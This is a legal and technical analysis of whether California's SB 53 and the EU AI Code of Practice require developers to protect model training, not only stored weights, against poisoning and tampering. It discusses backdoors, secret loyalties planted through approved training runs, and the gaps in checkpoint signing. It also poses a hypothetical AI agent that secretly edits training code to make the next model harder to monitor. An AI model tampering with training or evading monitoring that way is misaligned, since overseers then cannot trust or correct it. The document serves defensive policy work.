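The security commitment in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which was open for comment until January 15, 2025, was almost entirely about theft. Signatories would have had to address the risks from "possession" of unreleased weights and associated assets, such as unpublished algorithmic insights, and to stop people from obtaining them. The measures against insiders were background checks and training, and the commitment didn't mention sabotage. The draft called for protection to begin before the model was trained.

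The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) changed the aim from preventing possession to preventing "unauthorised access". It also expanded the definition of associated assets to include "any information critical to the training of the model", such as training data and training code. Companies would have had to protect these assets as well as the weights. The minimum standard was SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights.

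The security text first mentioned sabotage in this draft, as something that AI models might do. In a note on the changes, the drafters wrote that they had added models as an insider threat to account for "rogue internal deployment", in which a model acts against the company using it internally. They did not mention employees who poison data, and none of the example measures involved checking data for tampering. They also wrote that, in response to feedback about proportionality, companies could prioritize later checkpoints over earlier ones. The final Code keeps this flexibility in its rule on phasing in protections.

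The final version, published in July 2025, extended its coverage of sabotage to "model training and use", added the data check, and specified that background checks should cover people with write access. It removed associated assets from the aim of the security commitment and from the background checks. That term now appears only in the glossary's definition of exfiltration and is not itself defined. The final version also replaced the fixed SL3 minimum with the Security Goal that each company sets, and added to the security commitment the exemption for models weaker than an open one. It dropped a measure in both earlier drafts for storing weights on dedicated machines that host only equally sensitive material.

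The third draft included a note from the drafters on its changes, but they published no such note on these last ones. Their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* refers to difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", but it doesn't discuss training data or code. In case B, the third draft would have required the company to run a background check on the employee and control who could reach her dataset, since the dataset was an asset it had to protect. The final Code requires the company to look for signs of tampering in the data, but no listed measure specifically requires it to restrict who can edit the data.

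## Whether the duties cover stored weights only or training as well

The duties to protect model weights in SB 53 and the Code of Practice can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, they protect only existing weight files from being copied, replaced or edited. On the broad reading, they also cover tampering with the data, code or reward signals that produce the weights. Both readings cover the swapped checkpoint in case A. They differ over case B, in which an employee poisons a dataset without touching a weight file, and case E, in which an outsider plants poisoned text on public websites. The arguments for each reading are based on the wording of the two texts unless a source is named.

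### The case for stored weights only

SB 53 requires a framework to describe "cybersecurity practices to secure" unreleased weights. People usually secure things that already exist, and cybersecurity mostly means keeping unauthorized people out of computer systems. The clause also pairs "modification" with "transfer". Nobody can transfer weights without first gaining access to them, and lawyers often interpret a word based on the words around it, so "modification" may likewise mean something a person does to weights after gaining access. The law's definition of a critical safety incident fits this reading, since it lists modification between "access" and "exfiltration".

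A second argument is that modifying something means changing it from one state to another. A stored checkpoint has an obvious original state, the file the company saved, but the weights in a training run don't have one, because the company changes them at every step and nobody knows in advance what they will be. On this view, the employee in case B modified a dataset, and the company then modified its own weights.

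Legislators also referred to model development elsewhere in SB 53, where the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. They could have listed datasets and training code in the weight clause if they had wanted it to cover them.

The definition of AI integrity that Banerjee and Aarne use lists the weights, the training data and the infrastructure as separate things that nobody should tamper with. There would be little need to list the data if tampering with it already counted as tampering with the weights. So although the definition covers training, it seems to give little support to the broad reading of SB 53, which mentions only the weights.

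The broad reading is also hard to limit. Suppose a company posts flattering reviews of its own products, hoping that AI models will learn from them. If any deliberate influence on training counts as modifying weights, the company has modified the weights of every model trained on those reviews, and every large developer must describe how it guards against this. The narrow reading avoids this problem because it applies only when someone accesses the stored weights.

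The Code fits the narrow reading even better. Commitment 6 covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft, but not modification. Companies must also obtain assurance that their security works. In the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, the measures for this include simulated attacks on network and physical access, rewards for people who find flaws in public-facing systems, and software that monitors for suspicious activity. None of them specifically tests whether someone could corrupt a training run. An appendix on the sources of systemic risk mentions a model's vulnerability to exfiltration and to the removal of its guardrails, but not to poisoning.

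The best European evidence for the narrow reading is in the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, Article 15(5) requires cybersecurity measures for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Where appropriate, these must include measures against data poisoning (attacks that manipulate the training dataset) and model poisoning (attacks that manipulate pre-trained components used in training). Article 55, the source of the general duty behind the Code, contains neither term and requires only adequate cybersecurity. A developer's lawyer would argue that because legislators named data poisoning in Article 15, they left it out of Article 55 on purpose.

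In their guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen describe the Code's Security Goal as a statement of which attackers a company will prevent from "accessing or stealing" its models. Their summary of the Code's security rules mentions insiders and models that copy themselves elsewhere, but not sabotage of training. They include modification in their summary of SB 53's framework clause, but their table of reportable incidents shortens access, modification and exfiltration to "unauthorized access". They warn that the guide is no substitute for the official texts, and METR has no power to interpret either text, so the guide is better evidence of what laboratory staff are likely to believe than of what the Code requires.

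Lawyers' summaries of SB 53 are less helpful. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) restates the weight clause almost word for word. Another law firm, Goodwin, copies it exactly and takes no position on training. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* shortens it to securing unreleased weights, which omits the disputed word "modification".

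Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* comes closer to the narrow reading. It notes that legislators dropped SB 1047's requirement to have cybersecurity protections in place before training, and it describes SB 53 as focused on "deployment-stage obligations". Latham & Watkins describes the law as focused primarily on the development of frontier models. Both descriptions summarise the whole law, so they are little help in interpreting one word in the weight clause.

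### The case for training as well

SB 53 defines a model weight as a parameter that is "adjusted through training". Training is therefore the normal way for a weight to change, and someone who corrupts the training leaves the company with different weights from the ones it would otherwise have had. The clause covers the result, unauthorized modification, and does not require the person responsible to open a file, so it can be read to cover corrupted training even when the company runs the training itself.

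An earlier California bill, SB 1047, defined fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights" of a trained model by exposing it to additional data. SB 53's rule for counting computing power treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as modifications, which also suggests that modifying weights can include training.

The argument that there is no original state is weak in case B, because post-training starts from a saved base model and ends with a different set of weights. The argument is stronger for pre-training, where the weights start as random numbers. Even there, a company knows which data, code and settings it approved. It can treat the weights those would have produced as the proper result, although it can't calculate them without doing the training.

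The words "internal or external parties" also favour the broad reading. A company can keep nearly everyone away from its weight files, but it has to let the people who build its models change the datasets, reward signals and training code. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning pre-training or post-training data the primary way of attacking a model's integrity. On the narrow reading, a developer could fully describe how it prevents modification without mentioning data poisoning.

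Their paper opens with a fictional attack, set in 2028, that shows how much the narrow reading can miss. Chinese intelligence operatives trick employees of an AI company into giving up their credentials, then use those credentials to enter its internal systems and study the filters that remove bad training data. They flood public code repositories with text designed to pass those filters, and the company trains its next coding model on it. The model then writes subtly flawed software for American banks and government agencies.

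In this story, the operatives break into the company but do not copy or edit any weights. On the narrow reading, SB 53's weight clause would not require a framework to address any step of the attack.

Both texts also exist to prevent very serious harm. A backdoor that helps someone shut down a power grid is equally dangerous whether it came from a poisoned dataset or a swapped file.

One of the Code's recitals requires readers to interpret every commitment and measure "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". It adds that purposive interpretation (reading a rule according to its aim) is particularly important because AI is developing quickly. Another recital endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess.

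Supporters of the narrow reading must also explain the Code's objective of reducing "the risk of sabotage to model training and use", which would make no sense if the security duties had nothing to do with training. Their best reply is that this objective is a single exception, under which companies owe only the one listed measure, a check of the training data.

The contrast between Articles 15 and 55 can also support reading Article 55 as covering training. Article 15(5) lists data poisoning among the problems that cybersecurity measures should address, so "cybersecurity protection" in Article 55 can include it without naming it. The history of the Act also makes a deliberate omission less likely. The European Commission's 2021 proposal already mentioned data poisoning in Article 15, while the rules on general-purpose models were added in later negotiations. Article 55 is also much shorter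 and leaves the detail to codes of practice, and the recital that explains it mentions securing datasets as one way to provide the protection.

The broad reading still needs some limit to solve the problem of the flattering reviews. One could come from Banerjee and Aarne's distinction between infrastructure security, which includes access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats, and data auditing, which includes filters for poisoned content and records of where data came from.

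SB 53's phrase "cybersecurity practices" fits infrastructure security much better than data auditing. A moderate version of the broad reading would therefore require a framework to describe who can change the company's datasets, reward signals and training code, and how the company would detect improper changes. The framework would not have to explain how the company judges text from the public web. This version covers case B but not case E or the reviews. It also explains why the clause is about securing weights, since the purpose of controlling access to the training pipeline would be to protect the weights it produces.

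### How a California court would approach the question

California courts begin with the words of a statute, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Environmental Democracy Project v. Rael, Inc* (2025). A company that sold period products labelled as organic argued that the state's organic products law didn't apply to them. The trial judge agreed, but the appeal court held that the law covered all products sold as organic.

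The court explained that judges give words their ordinary meaning in the context of the whole statute. They may not add or ignore words, and they try to interpret the statute so that every phrase has an effect. They normally stop at the text if it has only one reasonable reading, and look at legislative history and public policy if it has more than one.

The weight clause would probably get past the first stage. Raphael (2025), in *Ambiguity Times Three*, points out that context can make clear words ambiguous. Raphael's example is a US Supreme Court case about a fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard to hide them from the authorities. The Court held that a fish, though plainly a tangible object, wasn't a "tangible object" under a law that Congress passed after an accounting scandal involving the destruction of documents. Similarly, "modification" on its own covers any change to the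 weights, but next to "cybersecurity" and "transfer" it may mean something narrower.

The rule against adding words gives some support to the broad reading. In the organic products case, the company wanted "no product" to mean no product that federal rules already covered, and the court refused to add that limit. A developer who argues that "modification" means only a direct change to a stored file also seems to need extra words. The developer could reply that "cybersecurity practices" already supplies a limit, but that phrase limits how the developer protects its weights, not how an attacker changes them.

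The rule that every phrase should have some effect does little to settle which reading is correct, because even on the narrow reading "modification" covers something "transfer" doesn't, the swapped checkpoint in case A.

Courts also try to avoid unreasonable results. In the organic products case, the court could not believe that legislators meant to protect people who buy dog food better than people who buy soap. It would be similarly odd to make a company address an employee who installs a backdoor by swapping a file, but not one who installs the same backdoor through a dataset. A developer could answer that this gap is less odd than it looks, because SB 53 is a light-touch transparency law that leaves out many dangers. The court also repeated a warning that judges should depart from clear wording to avoid absurdity only "most sparingly", so the argument works only if the clause is ambiguous.

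Earlier drafts would probably be weak evidence of what legislators intended. Legislators had removed a broad definition of "product" from the organic products bill, and the company argued that the law must therefore be narrower. The California Court of Appeal declined to guess why they had removed it, and cited a well-established rule that unpassed bills have "little value" as evidence of legislative intent. SB 1047 isn't quite an unpassed bill, since legislators approved it and the Governor vetoed it, but they may likewise have had many reasons for writing SB 53 differently.

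This weakens both sides' arguments. A developer arguing for the narrow reading can't rely heavily on SB 53's omission of the duties SB 1047 imposed before training, or on the July 2025 draft's separate requirement to describe cybersecurity practices. Someone arguing for the broad reading can't rely heavily on SB 53's removal of SB 1047's limit to "post-training" modifications.

Committee analyses of SB 53, the bill that became law, are more useful, although they offer some support for both readings. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection paraphrased the weight clause as covering access or modification, which suggests a narrow reading. But they also wrote that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment" when explaining why developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. That remark is only indirect evidence about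 weights, though it counts against the idea that the whole law is about deployment.

A state agency's opinion wouldn't settle the question either. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects “Uniquely Deferential” Standard For Review* (2025) reports a unanimous ruling that courts are "the final arbiters of statutory meaning", even when they review decisions of the state's Public Utilities Commission. Under the ruling, an agency's interpretation is one of several tools available to a court. If the Attorney General published a view on what "modification" covers, a court would probably consider it and then decide for itself.

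A developer also could not count on a court resolving the ambiguity in its favour. Raphael describes a 2024 criminal case in which the California Supreme Court found two readings equally plausible and chose the one that favoured the defendant, but SB 53's penalties are civil.

The moderate version of the broad reading seems most likely to succeed in California, because it gives "modification" its ordinary meaning while still giving effect to the word "cybersecurity". This prediction rests on general rules of statutory interpretation, and a judge who gave more weight to the word "transfer", or to the law's light approach to regulation, could reasonably choose the narrow reading.

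### How EU bodies would approach it

The Court of Justice of the European Union considers a provision's wording together with its context and the aims of the law it belongs to, whereas a California court may never get to legislative history and policy if it finds the words clear. The difference is one of degree, since Raphael notes that California judges can consider a statute's obvious purpose when they decide whether its words are ambiguous. The EU court can use recitals to help it choose between two possible meanings, but not to override an article.

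For Article 55 of the AI Act, this method favours the broad reading because "adequate" cybersecurity is a flexible standard, the recital mentions datasets, and the aim is to limit large-scale harm. A company that secured its finished weights but let anyone edit the training data would struggle to argue that its protection was adequate.

The Code is harder to predict because it is voluntary rather than legislation. It requires readers to follow any guidance that the AI Office publishes on the Act, so the office could settle much of the question without going to court. Until it does, the clause on purposive interpretation provides the strongest argument for reading the security commitment broadly.

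But that clause refers to systemic risks, so it doesn't cover tampering that would cause only minor harm. Another recital calls for measures in proportion to the risk, and the glossary defines "appropriate" measures as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company could accept that the Code covers sabotage of training and still argue that a particular control, such as requiring two people to approve every change to a dataset, isn't necessary.

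Two statements of purpose also conflict. The recital gives the general aim of mitigating systemic risk, while Commitment 6 gives the narrower aim of dealing with releases, access and theft. The broad reading of the Code's purpose is better supported, although lawyers often prefer the more specific statement. The recital applies to "all Commitments and Measures", which presumably includes Commitment 6, and the sabotage objective would be out of place if the narrower list were complete. The broad reading is weaker on what a company must do, because the Code lists so little.

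### Verdicts on cases A, B and E

The table applies each reading in its full form, without the moderate limit suggested above for SB 53.

| Case | SB 53, narrow | SB 53, broad | Code, narrow | Code, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: someone swaps a stored checkpoint | Covered | Covered | Covered if the swap involved unauthorised access | Covered |
| B: an employee poisons a post-training dataset | Not covered | Covered, if the change to the weights counts as unauthorized | Covered only by the check of training data | Covered, with further protections where appropriate |
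| E: an outsider posts poisoned text online | Not covered | Covered in principle, but screening web text is hardly "cybersecurity" | Not covered by the security commitment | Arguably covered, but no listed measure clearly fits |

Case A is easy to decide, except under the Code when the culprit already had permission to write to the storage. On the broad reading, that permission doesn't matter, because replacing a checkpoint during development is an obvious way to sabotage training.

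In case B, the choice of reading completely changes the result under SB 53 but only partly changes it under the Code. Under either reading, the Code requires a signatory to check its data for poisoned conversations. The broad reading also raises the question of whether the signatory should have restricted who could add them. Under SB 53, a developer that adopts the narrow reading has no duty under the weight clause to describe either precaution. Even under the broad reading, it is disputable whether the modification was unauthorized, because her colleagues had permission to run the training.

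The broad reading is weakest on Case E, under both SB 53 and the Code. The attacker is an "external party" under SB 53 and had no permission to influence the weights. But deciding which web pages a model should learn from is closer to editing than to computer security, and the moderate reading excludes Case E.

The Code offers a slightly better argument that the duties cover training. A company's Security Goal must take skilled outside groups into account, and the Code's definition of these groups doesn't require them to break in. A group could meet the definition while spending its whole budget on poisoned web pages. However, the goal is part of a commitment about unauthorized releases, unauthorized access and theft, and posting text on the web is none of these.

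SB 53's weight clause covers unauthorized modification but doesn't mention training. The Code mentions sabotage of training, but the only measure it lists in response is a check of the data. Suppose the employee in case B leaves the dataset alone and alters the reward signal, so that the model earns high scores for answers that favour a particular supplier. In California, a developer that follows the narrow reading could publish a framework that covers encryption and access to weight files but not reward signals. In Europe, the same developer could scan its training data as the Code suggests and find nothing wrong, because the employee didn't change the data.

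## Whether a change made by someone with permission is unauthorized

The employee in case B poisons a dataset that her job allows her to edit, and her colleagues then train the model on it with permission. Even if this training counts as modifying the weights, we still have to decide whether the modification was "unauthorized". SB 53 doesn't define the word, and neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies who in a company can authorize a change to a model.

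### Three tests of authorization

There are at least three ways to decide whether such a change is unauthorized. Courts have used versions of the first two in computer misuse cases, but none of them comes from SB 53 or the Code.

- **The access test** asks whether the person had permission to use the system. If an engineer's account may write to the checkpoint storage, any change she makes there is authorized, whatever her reasons.
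- **The act test** asks whether the company permitted this particular change. Permission to edit a file for one purpose isn't permission to edit it for every purpose.
- **The specification test** asks whether the change fits what the company has approved and published about the model, for example in a model specification, which describes how the model should behave.

Suppose an engineer has permission to start training runs. She starts one to make a model better at writing code and slips in examples that plant a backdoor. The table shows the result of each test for this case and for two others where the tests disagree.

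| Change | Access test | Act test | Specification test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer uses a run she may start to plant a backdoor | Authorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| She skips a required approval to fix behaviour that breaks the specification | Authorized | Unauthorized | Authorized |
| The company's board secretly approves a change that contradicts the specification | Authorized | Authorized | Unauthorized |

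The access test is the easiest to apply, because a company can check its permission settings. But SB 53 refers to modification by "internal" parties, and under this test that would cover only staff who got into systems they had no permission to use. The people who train the models could change them in almost any way without the change being unauthorized.

The act test requires someone to work out what the company permitted. That is simple if each run needs written approval. It's harder if the engineer can start whatever runs she thinks are useful, because the limits of her permission then depend on the nature of her job.

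The specification test can deal with a corrupt approval process, but it covers too much. Training often produces behaviour that nobody wanted, such as flattering users when the specification requires frankness. If every such failure were an unauthorized modification, ordinary engineering mistakes would count as security breaches, so the test would have to apply only to deliberate changes.

Whether the change is unauthorized also depends on what the company has written down. SB 53 requires a transparency report to include a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but not a description of how the model should behave. The Code, in the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, requires a Model Report to include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. The AI Office receives this report, while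 the public may get only a summary. The Code therefore provides more material for the specification test, although it doesn't use the specification to define authorization.

### Computer-misuse law as an analogy

Courts have often decided whether people with legitimate access to a computer break the law when they misuse it. Their rulings are only an analogy here because they concern the liability of the person who misused the computer, whereas SB 53 and the Code concern what a developer must do to protect its model.

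In the best-known case, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer used his valid login to search a licence plate database in exchange for money. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to exceed "authorized access". According to SCOTUSblog, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to him, such as particular files or databases. The officer was entitled to use the database, so his improper purpose didn't matter. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this "gates-up-or-down" inquiry might depend on authentication, such as whether someone got past a password.

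This is close to the access test. Under that test, an engineer who is allowed to start training runs would not exceed her authorized access by planting a backdoor.

However, the same Act has a separate provision about damage, which a federal appeal court read differently. *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (Costa, 2017) concerned an IT manager who was upset that his employer had fired a colleague. Over one weekend, he deleted 625 files of backup history, diverted executives' emails to his own account and changed a setting so that employees would later lose remote access. This cost the company over $130,000. Thomas argued that he could not have caused damage "without authorization" because he had full access to the system and his job sometimes required him to delete files.

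The court upheld his conviction. It reasoned that "without authorization" in this provision describes the damage, not the access, so the question was whether Thomas had permission for "that particular act of damage" (the act test). The lack of a specific company policy on deleting backups didn't help him. Where an employee has some general authority to impair a network, Costa suggested looking at the "expected norms of intended use". By the same reasoning, a company could show that it hadn't permitted a backdoor even if it had no written rule against backdoors.

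The Thomas ruling came before *Van Buren*, but the two cases concern different provisions, so they don't directly conflict. The damage provision also fits a backdoor fairly well, because damage under the Act includes harming the integrity of data or software, not just making it unavailable. Some courts also require a negative effect on the system, and one said such an effect could include an "unwanted characteristic."

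Even so, Banerjee and Aarne write that, as far as they know, the Act's application to employees who subvert models through legitimate access is "legally untested". They consider the Economic Espionage Act clearly applicable if a foreign government is involved. The engineer's case might be harder to prove than Thomas's. Thomas's colleagues testified that his changes didn't look like normal maintenance, whereas a few hundred bad training examples could look like careless work.

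### "Without permission" in California law

One clause of California's computer crime law, *Section 502* of the Penal Code (2024), applies to a person who knowingly accesses and "without permission adds, alters, damages, deletes, or destroys any data". The words "without permission" come just before the changes to the data, not before the access. The law defines data broadly enough to include both a training dataset and a weight file, so a prosecutor in case B could rely on the change to the dataset without proving that the employee also modified the weights.

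Section 502 exempts acts within the scope of a person's lawful employment, but only if they are "reasonably necessary" to a work assignment. Legislators added that condition in 1999. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Diana Maria Teran v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2025), they wanted to stop an employee whose job involves modifying or deleting files from maliciously deleting an entire database and then claiming that this was part of the job. An engineer who plants a backdoor in a training run she is allowed to start would have much the same excuse.

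Courts have disagreed about how far the law applies to insiders. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) concerned San Francisco's principal network engineer, who made himself the only person with administrative access to the city's network. When his managers reassigned him, he refused to give them working passwords. The court upheld his conviction for denying computer services without permission, even though the city had given him full access.

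But the court contrasted that offence with others in section 502 that include access as an element, among them the clause on altering or deleting data, and concluded that some parts of the law apply only to outside hackers. It didn't have to decide whether that clause was one of them. The 1999 change suggests that it isn't, because legislators would hardly have needed to take away an excuse from employees who delete databases if the clause never applied to employees.

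Other rulings are more favourable to insiders. The California Court of Appeal discussed an earlier case in which a police officer had used a department computer to look up information unrelated to his duties. The court in that earlier case found that he hadn't broken the clause on unpermitted access, because the department had given him access. According to a LexBlog post, state rulings conflict on whether section 502 requires hacking. The Daily Journal (2015), a legal newspaper, reported that some federal judges had interpreted "without permission" to require getting around technical barriers. The engineer doesn't get around any barriers, so she would not be liable on that view.

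The Teran case also suggests a problem with the specification test. Teran had worked for the Los Angeles sheriff's department and later shared court rulings about its deputies with a colleague at the district attorney's office. Prosecutors argued that she had used the department's data without permission. The California Court of Appeal held that the law didn't cover sharing purely public court records. It added that the results would be arbitrary if prosecutions depended on each organisation's policies and warnings.

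A test based on each AI company's specification would also give different results at different companies. This inconsistency matters less under SB 53, which already relies on each developer to write its own framework and doesn't make the employee a criminal.

### Why SB 53 may follow the act test

In SB 53's weight clause, "unauthorized" describes "modification or transfer", and the clause doesn't mention access. This wording is grammatically closer to the damage provision in Thomas's case than to the provision in *Van Buren*. The definition of a critical safety incident, which AGORA reproduces, lists unauthorized access and unauthorized modification separately. This suggests that a modification can be unauthorized even when the access was authorized.

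Courts also had a reason for interpreting access crimes narrowly that doesn't apply to SB 53. As Costa explained, a narrow reading avoids treating people as criminals for using a work computer for personal reasons or breaking a website's terms of service. If "unauthorized" in SB 53's weight clause includes the misuse of legitimate permissions, the only result is that a large developer must describe how it guards against such misuse.

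The act test seems the best reading of SB 53, although the argument for it rests on the wording and an analogy, and a court might prefer the access test. A developer could object that the clause covers only "cybersecurity practices" and that dishonest employees are a problem for their managers. This objection is weak because protection against insiders is an ordinary part of security and the clause itself mentions internal parties.

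In case B, the employee had permission to edit the dataset, but not to put a backdoor in it. Her colleagues approved a training run on data they believed was sound. So if poisoned training counts as modifying weights, her modification was unauthorized.

### Case D and the Grok prompt

At least one AI company has used the phrase "unauthorized modification" for a change apparently made by an insider. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other subjects. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change violated internal policies and bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI didn't name the person responsible, but it promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without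 review, which implies that an insider did it.

xAI's explanation fits the act test, because it was about a missing review and not about a break-in. The reference to internal policies also gives some support to the specification test. But this is only modest evidence of what the phrase normally means, since the company had an obvious interest in distancing itself from the change.

In Case D, the employee rewrites the system prompt without permission, so the change is unauthorized under the act test. But it falls outside SB 53's weight clause because the weights stay the same. If SB 53 had been in force in May 2025, its weight clause would not have required xAI's framework to address the risk of such a change.

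The Code comes closer to covering case D. A Model Report must include the system prompt, so secretly rewriting the prompt makes the report inaccurate. However, the Code doesn't require an update after every change. A company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable. An instruction to recommend one supplier would rarely do that, but an instruction to help with cyberattacks might.

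Case D, the rewritten prompt, is outside SB 53's weight clause. It is only arguably within the Code's security duties, because the Code's sabotage objective also covers model "use" but the data check listed under that objective would not find such a change.

### Case C and the executive who controls approvals

In case C, a senior executive uses the normal approval process to train a secret loyalty to himself into the model. Under the access test, the change is authorized because everyone who worked on the training run had permission. Under the act test, whether it is authorized depends on what the people who signed the request knew.

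If the request described the run as a routine improvement, the people who signed it approved only a routine improvement. If they knew about the loyalty and signed anyway, they approved this change through the company's process, but they and the executive may not have had the power to do so.

An executive normally acts on the company's behalf and answers to its board. His power to approve training runs for the company's purposes doesn't obviously include the power to make its product serve him personally, just as Thomas's power to delete files didn't let him delete them out of spite. Section 502 hints that the owner's permission is what matters, because it defines a computer contaminant, such as a virus, as instructions that act without the permission of "the owner of the information". The company usually owns the weights, not the executive.

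Engineers who carried out the executive's request, believing they were following the company's instructions, would have a good defence. This is by analogy with a 1987 case, discussed by the California Court of Appeal, in which an employee stopped another organisation from using his employer's computer system at the employer's request. The court in the 1987 case found no crime because the system belonged to the employer, and legislators later exempted acts that an employer requests. The executive would not have this defence, since he gave the instructions and hid their purpose from the company.

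So an executive who controls approvals can still make an unauthorized change, as in case C if the board didn't know about the loyalty. If the board knowingly approved it, only the specification test would treat the change as unauthorized. SB 53's wording gives that test little support, because a change that the company's highest authority wanted is hard to call unauthorized. The weight clause would then not cover a secret loyalty that the whole leadership supported.

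SB 53 leaves a lot for the developer to decide, even when the board is deceived. "Internal parties" presumably includes executives, but the law doesn't mention them. A company could publish a framework that treats any change with the right signatures as authorized, without explaining what would happen if the person who controlled those signatures was the threat.

The Code names senior management among its examples of insider threats, so a signatory can't reasonably leave executives out of its planning. Its definition also depends on whether an operation is "hostile", not on whether someone authorized it. A secret loyalty that serves an executive at the expense of the company and its users could be hostile even if it had every required approval. If the board wanted it too, "hostile" fits less well, because it's unclear whom the operation would be hostile to.

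The Code's governance rules may be more useful here than its security rules. A company can comply by making a board committee or independent body responsible for overseeing systemic risk, and by having an executive who doesn't run research or products monitor how the company manages it. If a deliberate change to a model requires an updated Model Report, the company must finish the report and a new risk assessment before it releases the change. The executive in case C would have to deceive the people who do this work or get them to help him. Requiring several people to approve a change is useful only if at least one of them can refuse him.

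Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about periods when AI capabilities advance suddenly, because executives may then be unusually tempted or pressured to subvert a very powerful model before their company's governance has caught up. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous.

Case C is therefore an unauthorized modification under SB 53 if the executive deceived the board and training counts as modification, though the weight clause may still be limited to catastrophic risks. Under the Code, it is an insider threat if the loyalty could cause harm on a large enough scale, but none of the listed security measures is designed to stop a fully approved training run.

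### Whether an AI agent is a "party"

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to fix a bug in some training code, and the agent also adds a few lines that will make the next model harder to monitor. The change is authorized under the access test, because the agent had permission to edit the code, but not under the act test, because the engineer asked only for a bug fix. Banerjee and Aarne expect that a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developer's) would have "ample opportunities" for such tampering if the developer had no safeguards against it.

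SB 53's weight clause also specifies modification by "internal or external parties". Elsewhere, the law uses "third party" for those who receive a model or assess its risks, which suggests that "parties" means people and organisations. Legislators mentioned the model in the provisions covering its own behaviour, such as circumventing oversight and deceiving developers, but they did not list it among those who might modify the weights.

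On the other hand, "internal or external" looks like an attempt to include everyone, and nothing in the law suggests that legislators wanted to exclude software that acts from inside the company. A court could also treat the agent as a tool and look for the person behind it. That works if the engineer told the agent to tamper with the code, or if an outsider hid instructions in a file that the agent read, but not if the agent acted on its own, because then the engineer neither wanted the change nor knew about it.

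The better reading of the text is that an agent acting on its own isn't a "party". Its tampering would then fall under the separate item on the internal use of models, and only if the harm could be catastrophic. But the incident definition covers unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights without specifying who makes it. If the agent's extra lines changed the weights of the next model and someone died as a result, the developer would have a strong reason to report it, whether or not the agent was a party.

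## What developers can protect and check while a model is training

Extending SB 53 or the Code to training is useful only if developers can prevent or detect tampering during training. They can confirm with near certainty that a finished model file matches an approved version. Nobody has an equivalent check for a training run in progress, so developers have to combine several weaker ones.

### Checking a finished file

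To check a finished file, the developer first runs it through a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight produces a completely different string, and there is no publicly known way to make a second file with the same string.

Second, the developer signs the hash, because an intruder who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the recorded hash. Only someone with the developer's private key should be able to produce the digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Large models consist of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a signing standard that lists every file with its hash and puts a single signature on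 the whole bundle. According to NVIDIA, the bundle covers configuration files as well as weights.

Third, the developer hashes the copy serving customers and compares the result with the signed reference. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled the server might be able to make it report the expected hash. If the developer compresses the model to run it more cheaply, the compressed version has a different hash and needs its own signed reference.

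These steps would expose the swap in case A if it happened after signing and the intruder didn't have the signing key. Google (2025) said its software library for signing models lets users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created, but that model could still contain a backdoor. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes hashing a model when it is ready for deployment, which is too late for case B. The company would sign the model the employee had already poisoned, and every later comparison would match.

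### Why the check fails during a run

Training changes the weights, and therefore their hash, at every step, whether or not anyone has interfered. Banerjee and Aarne write that there is "no stable reference hash" to check against. The developer would have to run the next step twice to know what the next hash should be.

Saved checkpoints are easier to protect because they don't change. The training software can sign each checkpoint when it saves it, and the next job can verify the signature before loading it. That would catch a checkpoint swapped in storage, even in the middle of development.

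Signing checkpoints wouldn't catch changes made to the weights between two checkpoints. Suppose a company saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and an intruder alters the weights in the chips' memory at step 500. Training continues from the altered weights, and at step 1,000 the software signs the result as genuine.

Engineers would probably notice crude changes to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that setting weights to zero leaves zeros visible in the file, and that adding random noise causes a sudden rise in the model's error, which engineers would see when they compared it with earlier checkpoints. A carefully trained backdoor may leave no such sign. Lamerton and Roger trained a secret loyalty into openly available models while also training them to stay close to the originals on ordinary conversations. In those conversations, the models' next-word probabilities barely changed.

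### Recording and repeating a run

A developer could keep a record of each training step. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing some or all of the following: the weights before and after the step, the gradients, the settings, the error, the batch of data and the random seeds. (A seed is the starting value for a random number generator, which determines such things as the order of the examples.) They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. For example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, not counting the other data.

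Recording only the run's inputs would take far fewer resources. These are the starting checkpoint, the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and the random seeds. An auditor could then repeat part of the run from those records and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. A mismatch would suggest that someone had altered the weights or used data or code that wasn't in the records.

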